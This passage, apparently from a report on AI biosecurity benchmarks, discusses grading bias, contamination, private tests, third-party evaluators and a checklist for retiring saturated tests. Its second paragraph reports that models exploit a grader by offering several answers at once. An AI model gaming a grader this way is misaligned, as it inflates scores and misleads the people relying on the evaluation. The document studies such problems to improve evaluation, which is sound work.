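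Systematic errors are worse because they can change the ranking. For World-Class Biology, Reflection used a jury of three models to grade answers, with a reference explanation and a rubric for each question. Versions of all three were also among the 13 models being tested, and the jury might have given higher scores to answers written in its members' own style. Experts could check this by regrading a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer. With 200 answers, they could measure an error rate of 10% to within about four percentage points.

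Models can also exploit a grader by giving several answers at once. Laurent and colleagues found that models tend to suggest many changes to a faulty protocol, so their prompt asks for only the most important error. Simple marking software also makes mistakes. In Reflection's tests, some models copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, and the software treated those answers as missing until Reflection corrected for this.

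Expert questions are also expensive. WMDP cost roughly $50 per question to develop, and SecureBio's process must cost much more, because it discarded more than a third of the questions virologists contributed and needed reviewers, non-experts with search engines, and another group of experts for the baseline.

Developers usually keep such expensive questions private to prevent contamination and avoid spreading hazardous information. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists World-Class Biology and SecureBio's molecular biology and pathogen tests as non-public, and reports that SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several leading AI companies. Outsiders found WMDP-Bio's length cue because they could download the questions. They can't check a private test this way, and developers tend to describe private tests less fully. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*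 found that OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for the company's own long-form biorisk questions.

Ho and Berg suggest trusting third-party tests more, since an AI company may have an incentive to test too little. Third-party testing helps, but SecureBio, one such tester, earns money from companies whose models it assesses. SecureBio has published principles for its assessments that build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and it kept control of its methods when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also publish a choices-only score and an estimated error rate for each private test without revealing any questions.

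Questions closer to real danger also prompt more refusals. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of SecureBio's pathogen questions, so its high score on the rest can't be compared with the score of a model that answered every question.

The next steps up in cost are agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to complete a piece of work, and laboratory trials like those with novices. Agentic tasks can saturate too. In the Beam report, three open models succeeded on every scored attempt at a DNA design task.

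### When to retire a test

A test can be finished for one purpose and still useful for another, so the decision should be about a particular use. SecureBio says that its public dashboard of scores will help it detect saturation, but a flat line on a chart is only a reason to look more closely. These checks are in rough order of cost:

1. **Write down the decision that the score is supposed to inform.** If a developer would do the same thing after a score of 85% as after 95%, the test is no longer useful for that decision. It may still work for unlearning experiments or for small models.
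2. **Compare the strongest models question by question.** Use several developers' models and the same method for all of them. If the differences are within the margin of error but scores are far from the ceiling, the test may only need more questions.
3. **Estimate the ceiling.** Have experts check a random sample of at least 100 questions, and regrade a sample of any written answers. If the best models are within about two margins of error of the ceiling, stop using the test to rank them.
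4. **Read the questions that every strong model misses.** If most are faulty, there is little left to measure. If most are sound, keep them as the start of a harder test.
5. **Try a harder test on models that tie.** If it separates them on a skill that matters for the decision, use it instead.
6. **Run the old and new tests together on several models before switching.** Otherwise nobody can tell whether a change in scores comes from the models or the questions. Afterwards, an occasional run of the old test can still catch a sudden drop caused by refusals or a formatting problem.
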